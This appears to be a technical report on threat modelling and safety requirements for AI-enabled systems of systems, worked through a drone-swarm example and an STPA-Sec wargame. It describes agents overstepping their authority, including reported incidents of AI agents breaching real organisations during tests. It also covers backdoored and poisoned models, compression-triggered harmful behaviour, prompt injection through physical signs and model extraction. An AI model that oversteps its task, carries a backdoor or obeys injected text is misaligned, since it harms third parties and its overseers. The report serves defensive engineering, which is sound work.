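# Threat models and safety, security and resilience requirements for AI-enabled systems of systems

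## What is an AI-enabled system of systems?

A system of systems is a set of independently run systems, which engineers call constituent systems, that together produce a result none of them could produce alone. In air traffic management, for example, airlines, airports and control centres each run their own equipment for their own reasons, and together they keep aircraft apart. Disaster response is another example, though it lasts only as long as the emergency. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), gives the international standard definition, which adds that each constituent system is useful by itself and has its own development, management goals and resources.

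A system of systems is AI-enabled when at least one constituent contains an AI component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Image classifiers and software agents built on language models are both AI components. A robotaxi fleet, together with a city's traffic signals, power grid and fire crews, forms an AI-enabled system of systems. Anyone responsible for the safety of such a system has to work out what could cause harm and then require someone to prevent it. The second task is often harder, because the people who could prevent the harm may work for a different organisation.

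### Two tests

Taken literally, "system of systems" describes almost anything, even a personal computer, since its disk drive, monitor and processor are each systems by the ordinary definition. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) proposes two tests, both of which an assembly must pass. Its parts must be operationally independent, meaning that they could still do useful work for their own customers if separated. They must also be managerially independent, meaning that they do in fact run independently, with separate owners or managers who keep them going for their own purposes. Complexity and geographical spread do not matter. Whether an air defence network qualifies depends on who buys and commands its parts, not on whether it fits on one warship or covers hundreds of square miles.

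A car is not a system of systems. Its engine, brakes and computers may come from dozens of suppliers, but an engine cannot transport anyone by itself, and the manufacturer decides what goes into the car and how it behaves. For the same reasons, a self-driving car is not a system of systems, however sophisticated its software is.

A city's robotaxi fleet is part of a system of systems if we also count the city services around it. A company runs the cars and the remote staff who help them. The city runs the traffic signals, a utility runs the grid that powers them, and the fire department runs its crews. Without the robotaxis, the signals would still direct human drivers and the crews would still fight fires. But whether passengers arrive and fire engines get through depends on all of these organisations together, as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 showed.

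The fleet on its own is a more doubtful case. Maier would not count an air defence network as a system of systems if a single entity acquired and ran it and had also removed the redundancy that lets its elements work alone. A fleet of cars with one owner and one dispatch centre looks rather similar. It is also unclear how separate the managers must be. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, takes Maier's managerial test to mean separate organisations with their own policies and rules. His own textbook, *Software Engineering*, uses a looser definition. Its section *Systems of systems classification* admits systems owned by one organisation but managed by different parts of it. The looser definition has some merit, since departments with different priorities also make day-to-day changes that conflict, and resolving those conflicts takes time.

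Maier draws the line there for two reasons. First, some design principles, such as giving each participant a reason to cooperate, matter far more in assemblies that pass both tests than in the rest. Second, assemblies that pass only one test tend to have problems. His example is the International Space Station, then under construction. Different national agencies were building the components, so nobody managed them all. But few of the components could do much alone, and the whole station depended on one Russian component to stay in orbit. NASA, which was integrating the station, had limited influence over whether that component would arrive on time, or at all. The same combination of independent managers and dependent parts occurs when an organisation builds a product around an AI model that another company hosts.

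### Four types, and the authority each leaves

Maier sorted systems of systems into three types by the form of central control. By 2008, US defence engineers were using four types, which ISO/IEC/IEEE (2019) made into an international standard. The type mostly determines what an engineer responsible for the safety of the whole system of systems can order and what he or she can only request.

In a directed system of systems, a central body builds and manages the whole for a purpose, and the constituents normally work for that purpose although they could work alone. Maier classes most integrated air defence networks as directed. Their radars, missile batteries and fighter aircraft serve one regional defence, but in battle they can fall back to less integrated arrangements, down to a gunner with binoculars. The engineer of the whole has nearly as much authority as a car manufacturer. According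 to SEBoK's *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, the owner may have the power and money to require changes inside the constituents. Maier adds that the designer can, up to a point, make a constituent act against its own interests.

An acknowledged system of systems also has objectives, a manager and a budget, but its constituents keep their own. Dahmann (2008) describes the two sets of management as running in parallel. The engineer of the whole can propose and coordinate a change, but the constituents' owners decide whether to make it. The usual example is the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, which the Missile Defense Agency manages as a whole while the contributing systems keep their own owners and funding.

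No one can compel the participants in a collaborative system of systems to cooperate. On the internet, a volunteer body called the Internet Engineering Task Force writes the standards but has no power to enforce them. The only enforcement comes from the large network providers, which can refuse to carry a misbehaving site's traffic. The engineer has authority only over the interfaces, and even that depends on offering the participants something they want. Maier cites the MPEG group, which standardised how a device decompresses digital video but deliberately left compression open, so firms could keep competing over it and had a reason to join. The arrangement also creates a security risk. According to Maier, the internet's distributed control relies on good intentions, and a node that misbehaves, by accident or on purpose, can do damage well beyond itself.

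A virtual system of systems has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. Maier's examples are the World Wide Web and national economies. In Dahmann's version, the constituents do not know about each other. There may be no engineer of the whole, so somebody can publish a standard but can only hope that others adopt it.

Maier was less sure of the types than of the two tests, and real systems do not always fit one type. The internet, for example, began as a directed project of the US Advanced Research Projects Agency and later moved away from that type. The closest example he gave to a city with robotaxis was the "intelligent transport system" that planners were then discussing, with private vehicles, public traffic control and shared data. He put it somewhere between collaborative and virtual, because no body controlled the standards and the participants would often pursue conflicting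 purposes. A robotaxi fleet that operates among traffic signals and fire crews seems to belong in about the same place.

Maier warns that engineers who mistake a collaborative system of systems for a directed one have less control than they think, and that they count on cooperation across administrative boundaries that does not reliably happen. For instance, a safety plan might depend on the city repairing a dead signal within the hour when the city never agreed to do so. Much of the early guidance does not help with this problem because it dealt with acknowledged systems of systems, which have a manager. SEBoK reports a growing recognition that most cases are collaborative or virtual. The US defence department's main guide dates from 2008. George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide*, which describes a revision that began in 2025, calls the 2008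 text largely out of sync with the technical literature.

### A drone system with one supervisor

A city is hard to reason about, so a smaller example is useful for working through methods. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) describe a swarm of drones that watches the perimeter of a base. AI does enough of the work that one person can supervise the whole swarm. They built a wargame around this example at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

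The operator tells an agent what the mission is, and the agent works out what the drones should do. (The diagram labels it only "Agent", but it presumably uses a language model, because the wargame included an attack on its language-model memory.) The agent acts through a tool server, software that offers it functions to call, in this case for surveillance and drone flight. A flight control system turns mission commands into movement. A computer vision model examines sensor data and reports detections, such as a person near the fence. The operator receives alerts and status reports.

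Walsh and colleagues never call this a system of systems, and by Maier's tests it might not be one. If the base owned every part and decided when each part changed, the drones would be more like the car than the city. The setup starts to qualify when different organizations control the parts. An outside company could plausibly host the language model and update it on its own schedule, a second supplier could maintain the vision model for several customers, and aircraft from another service could share the airspace. The diagram would list the same parts whether one organization controlled them or several.

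### Loss, hazard, threat and requirement

A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system will not accept. Walsh and colleagues list four for the drones: death or injury, damage to equipment or property, failure to defend the base, and exposure of sensitive information.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. A drone flying too close to another aircraft is in a hazardous state, even if the other pilot turns away and avoids a collision. A surveillance system that fails to detect intruders is also in a hazardous state, even when there are none. Engineers separate hazards from losses because they can change the state of their own system but usually have very little influence over the other pilot or the intruder.

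A threat is anything that could cause the hazard, together with the way it would do so. Security specialists often use the word only for deliberate attacks, but the broader sense also covers accidents. In that sense, a failing sensor and a person with a radio jammer are both threats, because either could bring a drone too close to an aircraft. A threat model is a structured account of such threats.

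A requirement turns the analysis into an obligation that can be tested, by naming the part that must comply and the conditions. An example, with invented numbers, is "The flight control system shall keep each drone at least 50 metres from any other aircraft, in winds up to 40 kilometres an hour." "Drones should be safe" is too vague to be a requirement. A car manufacturer can set requirements for any part of the car, but in a system of systems, a requirement may have to apply to a part run by someone who has never heard of the person writing it.

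The requirements in this report cover safety, security and resilience, and one event can involve all three. Suppose a drone patrolling the north fence loses its satellite positioning signal and begins to drift. A safety engineer cares less about the cause than about whether the drone could hit someone, and may well require it to land at once. A security engineer has to consider that someone may have jammed the signal on purpose, and that an attacker will pick the worst moment and try again if the jamming works. Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going through a disturbance, recover the rest and adapt afterwards. A resilience engineer therefore asks whether another drone covers the gap along the fence, how soon the first one returns to work, and whether the next loss of signal does less harm.

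These concerns overlap a good deal. Walsh and colleagues hold that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in malicious intent, so fixing a flaw may prevent both. That seems right for the drifting drone, where a backup means of navigation would help whatever caused the loss of signal. It seems less true of the rule that the drone should land at once, which is good safety practice but also gives an intruder with a jammer a reliable way to stop drones from patrolling the north fence.

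### Learned behaviour and independent change

Two features of AI-enabled systems of systems make all of this harder than ordinary safety engineering. The first is that nobody wrote down the AI component's behaviour. In conventional software, a programmer turns a rule into code, and a reviewer can compare the code with the requirement. Walsh and colleagues note that an AI model takes in raw data such as images rather than structured fields, learns from examples, and holds what it learned as a statistical model without explicit logic. Suppose the drones must report every unidentified person inside the fence. A reviewer who opens the vision model finds a very large number of numerical weights, but no line that defines a person. Engineers mostly have to test the model on images and count its mistakes, and the count supports a claim about similar images. It may reveal very little about a person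 crawling through heavy rain unless the test images included crawling people and rain.

The other feature is that the constituents change independently of one another. This follows from managerial independence and predates AI. SEBoK notes that a constituent may go on changing independently of the whole, and that the whole can then behave in unexpected ways even when engineers understand each constituent well. Testing is harder because constituents are developed on different schedules and a full test after every change costs too much. Often the only good measurements come from models and simulation or from live operation, which is a dangerous way to discover failures that can kill people.

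AI and systems of systems each pose problems that are worse in combination. A trained model tends to do well on data that resembles its training data, and in a system of systems, the other systems produce much of the data the model receives. If a city replaces its signal lamps, or a fire department changes how its crews wave traffic through, a robotaxi's cameras pick up something new, and the car may drive worse even though the company has not changed it. Conversely, a company that retrains its driving model may change how its cars behave around a fire engine, and it cannot give the fire department a full list of the changes because it does not know them all.

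## How can an AI component fail or be attacked?

An AI component can fail because of its training data, the model itself, the inputs it receives in operation, gradual change in its environment, or other parts of the system relying on its output. Most of these failures can be accidental or deliberate. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a study of how the US Air Force tests AI, uses the term "AI corruption" for both kinds. The term covers fog that distorts a camera's view as well as an attacker breaking into the server that runs the model.

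The chapter also warns against concentrating on the novel attacks. Insiders, flawed software and insecure networks threaten AI-enabled systems too, and frequently matter more. For example, someone who stole the drone operator's password could send the swarm home without knowing anything about machine learning.

### Training data

The simplest failure comes from a gap in the training data. The National Academies note that a model trained without data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in the cold. Suppose the supplier of the drones' vision model collected all its images in summer. On a snowy night, the model might miss a person at the fence whom it would have found in July. If every drone runs the same model, they may all miss the person, and sending more drones will not help.

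In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with the training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes poisoning that makes the whole model worse from poisoning that changes its answers in a few cases. The first kind is usually easy to notice because ordinary accuracy scores fall. The second is more worrying for the drones. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to give a wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. A vision model with a backdoor could pass every acceptance test and then ignore an intruder wearing the trigger pattern.

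More testing cannot rule out a backdoor, because nobody can test every possible trigger. The National Academies recommend making the data hard to tamper with. They also recommend monitoring the component while it runs to detect attacks that degrade its performance generally. This monitoring would probably miss a backdoor that an intruder uses only once.

An attacker can tamper with training data without breaking into the supplier's offices. Large image collections are often lists of links to images on other people's servers, so no single organisation controls the data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

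### The model and its supply chain

The base in the drone example would probably buy its models rather than train them. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), security researchers at Intel, write in *Threat Modeling for AI* that training from scratch is so expensive that developers often start from other people's datasets and pretrained models. Security teams then have little or no visibility into how those datasets and models were made. They may not be able to find planted behaviour by inspecting the weights, and Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that it can persist through later safety training. Vassilev and colleagues also cite theoretical work on backdoors that no inspection could detect, though nobody has yet shown that these are practical.

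A model can also change between testing and use. Drones carry small computers, so engineers often compress a model through quantisation, which stores its weights less precisely, typically in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. The rounding errors can make the compressed model easier to fool than the original. Worse, an attacker can prepare a language model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once someone compresses it with a widely used method. If the base tested and approved the full version of its agent but then ran the compressed one, it would not have tested the model directing the drones.

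Some attacks extract information from a model without changing its behaviour. By sending a model many inputs and studying its outputs, an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of its training data. If the drones' training images show where the cameras cannot see, an attacker who recovers them has caused one of the base's four losses, the exposure of sensitive information, even though every drone still flies correctly.

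An attacker can use the same kind of questioning to build a working copy of the model, then use the copy to prepare other attacks in private. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's own attack team did this to an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. The team found inputs that the copy mishandled and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

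### Inputs in operation

An image classifier in effect draws boundaries between images it labels "person" and images it labels something else. Its odd mistakes may arise because these boundaries depend partly on features that people do not use. An attacker can therefore look for a change that barely matters to a human viewer but moves the image across a boundary. Researchers have done this with physical objects, including black and white stickers on road signs and printed spectacle frames that defeat face recognition. Systems that locate objects as well as name them are harder to fool, since the pattern must work at different distances and angles and in different light, but Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack designed to fool these systems too.

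Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. Attacks that work on one model often work on another, so an attacker can develop an attack on a substitute model. Attackers who can query the real model often need fewer than 1,000 queries. The drones could record an intruder clearly but raise no alert, and the agent would continue the patrol as normal.

Real attackers may use simpler methods. In one investigation that Vassilev and colleagues cite, investigators examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing a special pattern. Designers of a perimeter system should probably worry about a person hiding under a tarpaulin before a person wearing a jacket with a mathematically optimised pattern.

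Three families of defence have held up against these attacks: training on adversarial examples, averaging the model's answers over noisy versions of an input, and mathematically proving that small changes cannot alter an answer. All three reduce accuracy or require more computing power, and the proofs do not scale well to large models. Adding a thermal camera instead may not help, since Vassilev and colleagues report that a model which combines several kinds of sensor data does not automatically resist an attack on one of them. Training on clean data alone does not seem to teach the model to use the second sensor as a check on the first.

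Unfamiliar conditions can cause the same missed detection without an attacker. AI models cannot reliably recognise when an input is unlike their training data; as the National Academies put it, "they do not know what they do not know." If smoke from a grass fire drifts across the fence, the vision model may keep reporting that nobody is there. The operator then cannot tell whether the area is empty or the model cannot interpret the image.

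Prompt injection is an attack on components that follow instructions in ordinary language. A language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so it may follow text planted in the data as if it were an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't interact with the system directly but puts the text somewhere the system will read it, and the legitimate user suffers the consequences.

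*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) extends a kind of attack previously associated with chatbots and email to the physical world. It targets models that interpret both images and language by placing misleading signs where a vehicle's camera will see them. The researchers automated the search for effective wording and tested the attack on a drone making an emergency landing, a drone tracking objects from the air, autonomous driving, and a real robotic vehicle. They conclude that defences have to go beyond those designed for adversarial patterns.

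The attack matters to the base even if its current vision model cannot read. A supplier might replace that model with one that understands language, in the hope that it will handle unusual scenes better. The system diagram would look the same, but a sign outside the fence could then redirect a drone to the wrong landing place. Current defences do not stop every prompt injection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume one can happen wherever a model reads untrusted material, and limit what the model can do.

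### Drift

A model can also perform worse over time without being changed. As dirt builds up on a lens or the landscape changes, the input data slowly become less like the data the model was trained on. The National Academies add that an update to a sensor's software can have the same effect, and they call detecting such shifts a major challenge.

Suppose the company that makes the drones' cameras releases an update that makes the pictures look sharper to people. The vision model was trained on the older pictures, so it now misses a few more intruders each week. Staff at the base may never connect the missed intruders with the update, since the camera company and the model's supplier could each truthfully report that its own part works.

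The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but this gives attackers another chance to poison it. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in industrial plants that use AI to detect cyberattacks. Normal sensor readings drift as a plant ages, so operators often retrain the detector on data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can train the detector to accept them, so that the real attack later goes unnoticed. A vision model that learned continually from the base's footage would have the same weakness, because an intruder could try to train it to treat suspicious activity as normal.

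### Outputs that others trust too much

An AI component's output is usually an estimate, but the next part of the system may treat it as a fact. For example, the vision model might give a shape by the north fence a 45 percent chance of being a person, while the system raises an alert only above 50 percent. The agent then receives "no detection" and moves the drone to the east fence. The vision model's estimate may have been reasonable, but the north fence loses its cover because the system didn't pass the uncertainty on to the agent.

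Passing on the 45 percent confidence score would help, but it would somewhat weaken security. Attackers can craft misleading inputs more easily when they can see how confident a model is, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat confidence scores as something to protect separately from the model's answers. The base could reasonably give the scores to its own agent and withhold them from everyone outside. The agent's output may also become another agent's input, which allows an error to spread further.

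People also over-trust AI outputs. Some research suggests that programmers who rely too heavily on AI coding assistants write less secure code. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the more people rely on a model, the more an attacker gains by manipulating it subtly. For example, an operator who has watched the swarm perform well for six months is a better target than a new operator.

### An agent that exceeds its authority

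An agent can cause harm even when its data are sound, its model is working and nobody is attacking it, because it may take a step towards its goal that no one authorised. If the operator asks the drone agent to find out who is near the fence, the agent might send a drone over a neighbour's land or log in to a nearby company's security cameras. This kind of failure deserves a separate place in a threat model because the usual defences are designed to detect bad inputs or intruders, and it involves neither. More capable agents may make the problem worse, as they can find more ways to reach a goal.

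Developers have reported real cases. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

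These cybersecurity tests show that agents can cross from a test into another organisation's systems. Because developers ask agents to attack something in such tests, the results do not show how often an agent on surveillance duty would leave its assigned task. Who was harmed also matters for a system of systems, because an agreement between the base and its suppliers would not cover the neighbour whose cameras the agent entered.

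### What the two main catalogues contain

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. It has the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both list "tactics", which are an attacker's goals, such as getting into the system, and "techniques", which are ways of achieving them. CyberDefenders count 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release of ATLAS. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, and the two new ones cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

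The catalogue is growing quickly. The September 2025 version of MITRE ATLAS has 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and expanded ATLAS's coverage of agents and language models. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and to look for techniques that attackers depend on.

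More companies now contribute to the list, so a longer list does not necessarily mean that attacks have become more common. Some of the case studies were not crimes, including the Microsoft exercise, and Vassilev and colleagues note that several others were demonstrations by researchers. MITRE now labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it, starting with "feasible" for techniques that have worked only in research. A designer with limited time should use these labels to decide which techniques to address first.

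NIST's AI 100-2 is a textbook-like taxonomy that separates attacks on predictive AI, such as the drones' vision model, from attacks on generative AI, such as a language-model agent. It then classifies them by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals include making the system unavailable, corrupting its results, extracting private information and, for generative AI, misusing the system. The taxonomy also describes defences, many of which later attacks have defeated. NIST planned to update it every year, but the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues is still the current one, so ATLAS is a better source for recent attacks on agents.

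Neither catalogue shows which threats matter most to the base. AI 100-2 expressly excludes failures without an attacker, so it does not cover the snowy night or the camera update. It also does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it is a poor guide to an agent that oversteps on its own. The US Defense Department's guide to AI cybersecurity, DoD (2025), relies heavily on ATLAS to match threats to stages of a system's life, but leaves each organisation to choose its safeguards and its tolerance for risk.

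Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues raise a more practical objection to ATLAS. A security team uses it by taking an attack and checking whether each step could happen in its own product. The team therefore needs to see every stage of development and operation, which it cannot do if it buys its model from another company. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose starting from the things worth protecting, such as datasets, model weights, inputs and outputs, and asking what an attacker who controlled one of them could do to the next. The team writes down an assumption wherever it cannot see inside a supplier.

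The base could assume, for instance, that an attacker may have influenced the vision model's training data. It would then ask what happens if the model misses one particular person, without knowing how the attacker caused the miss. The same question would cover the snow, although the method was designed for attacks. The answer depends on two things that no list of attacks on AI includes: whether another sensor covers that stretch of fence, and what the agent does when it receives no alert.

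## How do engineers find the threats to the whole system?

Engineers can find threats to a whole system by starting from the losses they want to prevent and working back through the commands and information that pass between its parts. Checking each part separately is not enough, because parts that all work as designed can still cause a loss together. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case in Washington State, where a local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The cars were disabled when car ferries carried them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries had both worked as intended, so an engineer at either company could have tested every component and found nothing wrong.

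The handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find causes like this one. An analyst names the losses and hazards, draws a diagram of who controls what, lists the commands that would be unsafe, and then explains how each unsafe command could come about. William Young and Leveson later extended the method to deliberate attacks as STPA-Sec, which considers attackers only in the last step and leaves the earlier steps unchanged. This order suits defenders, who know a lot about their own system and usually very little about who will attack it or how.

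### Losses and hazards

The analysis begins with the system's stakeholders. Leveson and Thomas suggest asking what each of them values and rewriting every answer as a loss. In *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017) combined STPA-Sec with a stakeholder exercise to derive security requirements from the mission. They criticise engineers for usually treating the security of physical systems as defence against threats, ignoring the setting in which the system will operate, and often adding the defences too late. For the drones, the analysis produces the four losses given earlier, from death or injury to the exposure of sensitive information.

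The defending team in the Software Engineering Institute's wargame then listed seven hazards. A drone could fly too close to another object in the air or to the ground. The system could report an intruder who is not there or miss a real one. It could send information over an insecure channel or release it to someone unauthorized to receive it. An adversary could also capture a drone. Leveson and Thomas advise stopping at about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are hard to spot in a longer list.

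A hazard has to describe the state of the whole system, such as "the system does not detect an intruder." "The vision model misses a person" is only one possible cause of that hazard. An engineer who records the vision model's mistake as the hazard will probably spend the rest of the analysis on the model, and may improve it without ever checking whether a drone was there to take the picture.

Engineers turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. For example, "The system does not detect adversarial activity" becomes "The system must detect adversarial activity." The constraint is almost no help to a designer, but a reviewer can use it to trace every later finding back to a hazard and a loss.

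Engineers also have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas draw the boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. Everything else is the environment, and engineers using STPA assume the worst about it. If an outside company hosts the drone agent's language model, the base might do better to leave the model outside the boundary and assume that it will sometimes give terrible orders. The resulting design would be more cautious than one that relies on a supplier the base cannot instruct.

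### The control structure

A controller is any person, program or organisation that gives commands to achieve a goal. In a control structure, commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The drone operator is at the top, the agent is below the operator, and the flight control system is near the bottom.

Each controller also has what Leveson and Thomas call a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. The agent's process model might show two drones watching the north fence and nobody near it. If the model is wrong, the controller can give a disastrous command even if its decision rule is sound. The Mars Polar Lander's software was designed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded, which engineers knew about but had left out of the software requirements. The software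 treated the false signal as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Just drawing the diagram can expose a flaw, such as a controller that gives a command without the feedback it needs to choose well. For each of a controller's responsibilities, the analyst asks what the controller must know and where that information comes from. If the agent is responsible for keeping the fence covered, it must know which stretches are unwatched. In the diagram by Walsh and colleagues, the drones report their positions, status and detections to the agent. The agent could work out the gaps from the positions, but only if someone designed it to. Otherwise, it receives the same "no detection" whether a stretch is clear or unwatched.

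The diagram can also include the people who change an AI component. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to a system in which language models call other software, and treats the data scientists' changes to those models as a control action. For the drones, the vision model's supplier would be a controller whose commands include "install a new version". An analyst would then look for feedback to the supplier on how the model performs at the base, and might well find none.

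Leveson and Thomas stress that, even in ordinary systems, an arrow in the diagram does not mean that the part below will obey. This matters more in a system of systems. In a city's diagram, the robotaxi company, the fire department and the signal engineers would mostly appear side by side, with none commanding another. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers in this position may each assume that another has dealt with a problem.

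### Unsafe control actions

A command can be unsafe in four ways. It can be missing when the system needs it, given when it would do harm, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or, if it has a duration, stopped too soon or continued too long.

Walsh and colleagues list an unsafe control action, UCA-05, in which the drone does not issue an alert when an unidentified person is present. The table also includes invented examples for the same alert and for another command, the order to leave a route and investigate something.

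| How the command is unsafe | Alert to the operator | Order to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No alert when an unidentified person is present | No drone checks a moving tarpaulin near the fence |
| Given | An alert for every guard on a normal patrol | A drone leaves its route while nothing else is watching that stretch of fence |
| Mistimed | The alert arrives after the person has left the fence | The drone sets off after the person has gone |
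| Held too long or stopped too soon | The alert clears while the person is still inside | The drone circles a fallen branch for ten minutes |

Strictly speaking, an alert is feedback, because it travels up to the operator. According to Leveson and Thomas, this kind of mix-up usually makes little difference, since analysts look for missing and delayed feedback in the last step anyway.

A well-written entry names the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the hazard that follows. The context determines whether the command is unsafe. For example, the drones can leave a route to investigate by design, but doing so is unsafe when nothing else is watching the fence. The context should describe the true situation rather than what the agent believes, because engineers look for the reasons behind a false belief in a later step.

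Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command will fit one of them. This doesn't guarantee that an analyst will find every unsafe command, because each category can hold any number of entries and the analyst has to think of the contexts. For example, no step in the method would prompt an analyst to consider whether a second drone is nearby.

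Engineers using STPA keep an entry on the list even when a safeguard exists, because dropping it would assume that the safeguard always works. For example, if a guard with a dog also walks the fence, the missing alert stays in the analysis, since the guard could be at the other end of the base.

### From an unsafe action to an attack

In the last step, engineers work out how each unsafe action could happen. A controller may give a bad command, or a good command that never takes effect. For the missing alert, the simplest causes are physical, such as a drone's computer losing power. The rule for raising alerts may be wrong, for example if it ignores anyone in a uniform. The information behind the decision may be wrong or missing, as when the vision model misses a person in snow. Or the drone may send the alert correctly, but a broken radio link stops it from reaching the operator.

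To turn this into STPA-Sec, the analyst also asks at each point whether an adversary could cause the problem. Leveson and Thomas suggest checking whether someone could inject, fake, alter, intercept or read the command or the feedback. For example, a radio link may fail because an adversary jammed it, and the man in the uniform may be wearing a stolen one. An analyst who already knows how an accident could happen often needs only a few minutes to find the matching attack.

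The most instructive scenario in the wargame involved no tampering. The drones automatically investigate ambiguous signatures, meaning sensor readings that might be a person. The attackers create one somewhere harmless, perhaps by leaving a warm, roughly human shape under a blanket near the east fence. The vision model reasonably classifies the reading as uncertain. A drone leaves its planned route along the north fence to investigate, and the flight control system takes it safely to the east fence. Meanwhile, someone climbs the north fence, and the operator gets no alert because no camera captured the climber.

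Every part of the system worked as intended. A better vision model would help only if it could rule out the blanket from a distance, and the attackers could then make a more convincing decoy. A deer could also draw the drone away while somebody happened to be climbing the fence. Walsh and colleagues report that the defenders had no mitigation for this attack, and they judged that it would succeed.

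Reversing UCA-05 gives "The drone must issue an alert when an unidentified individual is present", but a drone cannot do this if it is somewhere else. The scenario shows that the constraint should apply to the order to investigate. The agent must not send a drone off its route unless another working sensor is already covering the stretch of fence the drone will leave. If no other sensor is covering it, the drone should stay on its route and the agent should pass the ambiguous reading to the operator.

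The attackers' other ideas help test this wording. If they trigger investigations by two drones at once, the constraint still works, because it protects the fence regardless of how many drones the base has. If they try to overwhelm the operator with alerts, the constraint makes the problem slightly worse, because it sends unresolved readings to the operator. The base would also need to limit how many of these readings it sends.

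Writing scenarios is probably the weakest part of the method, because it relies most on imagination. Thomas (2025) presents a more formal way to write them in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, because new practitioners may get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

### The wargame

Walsh and colleagues presented the results of their wargame in March 2026. A Blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks on the drones and choose defences, and a Red team used a modified version to plan attacks. Earlier research at the institute had found that people who test generative AI by attacking it tend to concentrate on the model, neglect the system around it, and fail to connect their attacks with real-world harm. The wargame partly tested whether system theory would help attackers do better.

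Red did not know all of Blue's design, and it started from what any surveillance drone has to do: decide on a mission plan, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, fly a stable course, and recognise and remember anything worth reporting. Blue's system had all five functions. Keeping the design secret is therefore unlikely to protect a base much from an attacker who reasons this way.

The teams named the same four losses but ranked them differently. Blue put death and injury first and the exposure of sensitive information last, while Red put sensitive information first. If Blue had budgeted by its own ranking, it would have spent least on protecting what Red most wanted. The teams also identified mostly the same hazards, although Blue missed one that Red found, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

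Red proposed 21 attacks, 11 of which Blue had not anticipated. Walsh and colleagues considered 20 of the attacks relevant to Blue's system. They judged that 3 of the 21 would succeed, 7 would partly succeed and 11 would fail.

These outcomes are judgements about how each attack would fare against Blue's chosen defences. Walsh and colleagues describe no test on real drones, and they do not say who scored the attacks or what counted as partial success. One failed attack was to disguise intruders as friendly troops. Blue planned to identify its own people with AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can read, so the disguise alone would not work, though an intruder who copied a tag might still get through. Another attack used printed patterns to hide intruders from the vision model. Blue had considered adversarial training and preprocessing the images, but Walsh and colleagues concluded that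 only practical testing could show whether these defences would work.

One match between two teams cannot show how often attacks on drone swarms succeed. With different people on the Red team, the 48 percent of attacks that at least partly succeeded could easily have been 20 or 80 percent. No comparison team used another method, so the exercise gives little support to the claim that system theory made Red more effective. Red listed attacks well beyond the AI, including very thin wires to bring down drones, radio jamming and ways to drain batteries, but the same people might have thought of these without system theory.

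The result for Blue is more informative because it shows that completing the steps of STPA-Sec does not guarantee a complete list. Blue had completed them all on a fairly small system and still had not anticipated eleven of one Red team's proposals, about half of the total. Giving a second team the same losses and asking it to attack the system may be a remedy that takes little effort.

### What older methods start from

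Engineers had several ways of finding threats before STPA, and most still use them. Each method has a different starting point, which largely determines which threats it misses.

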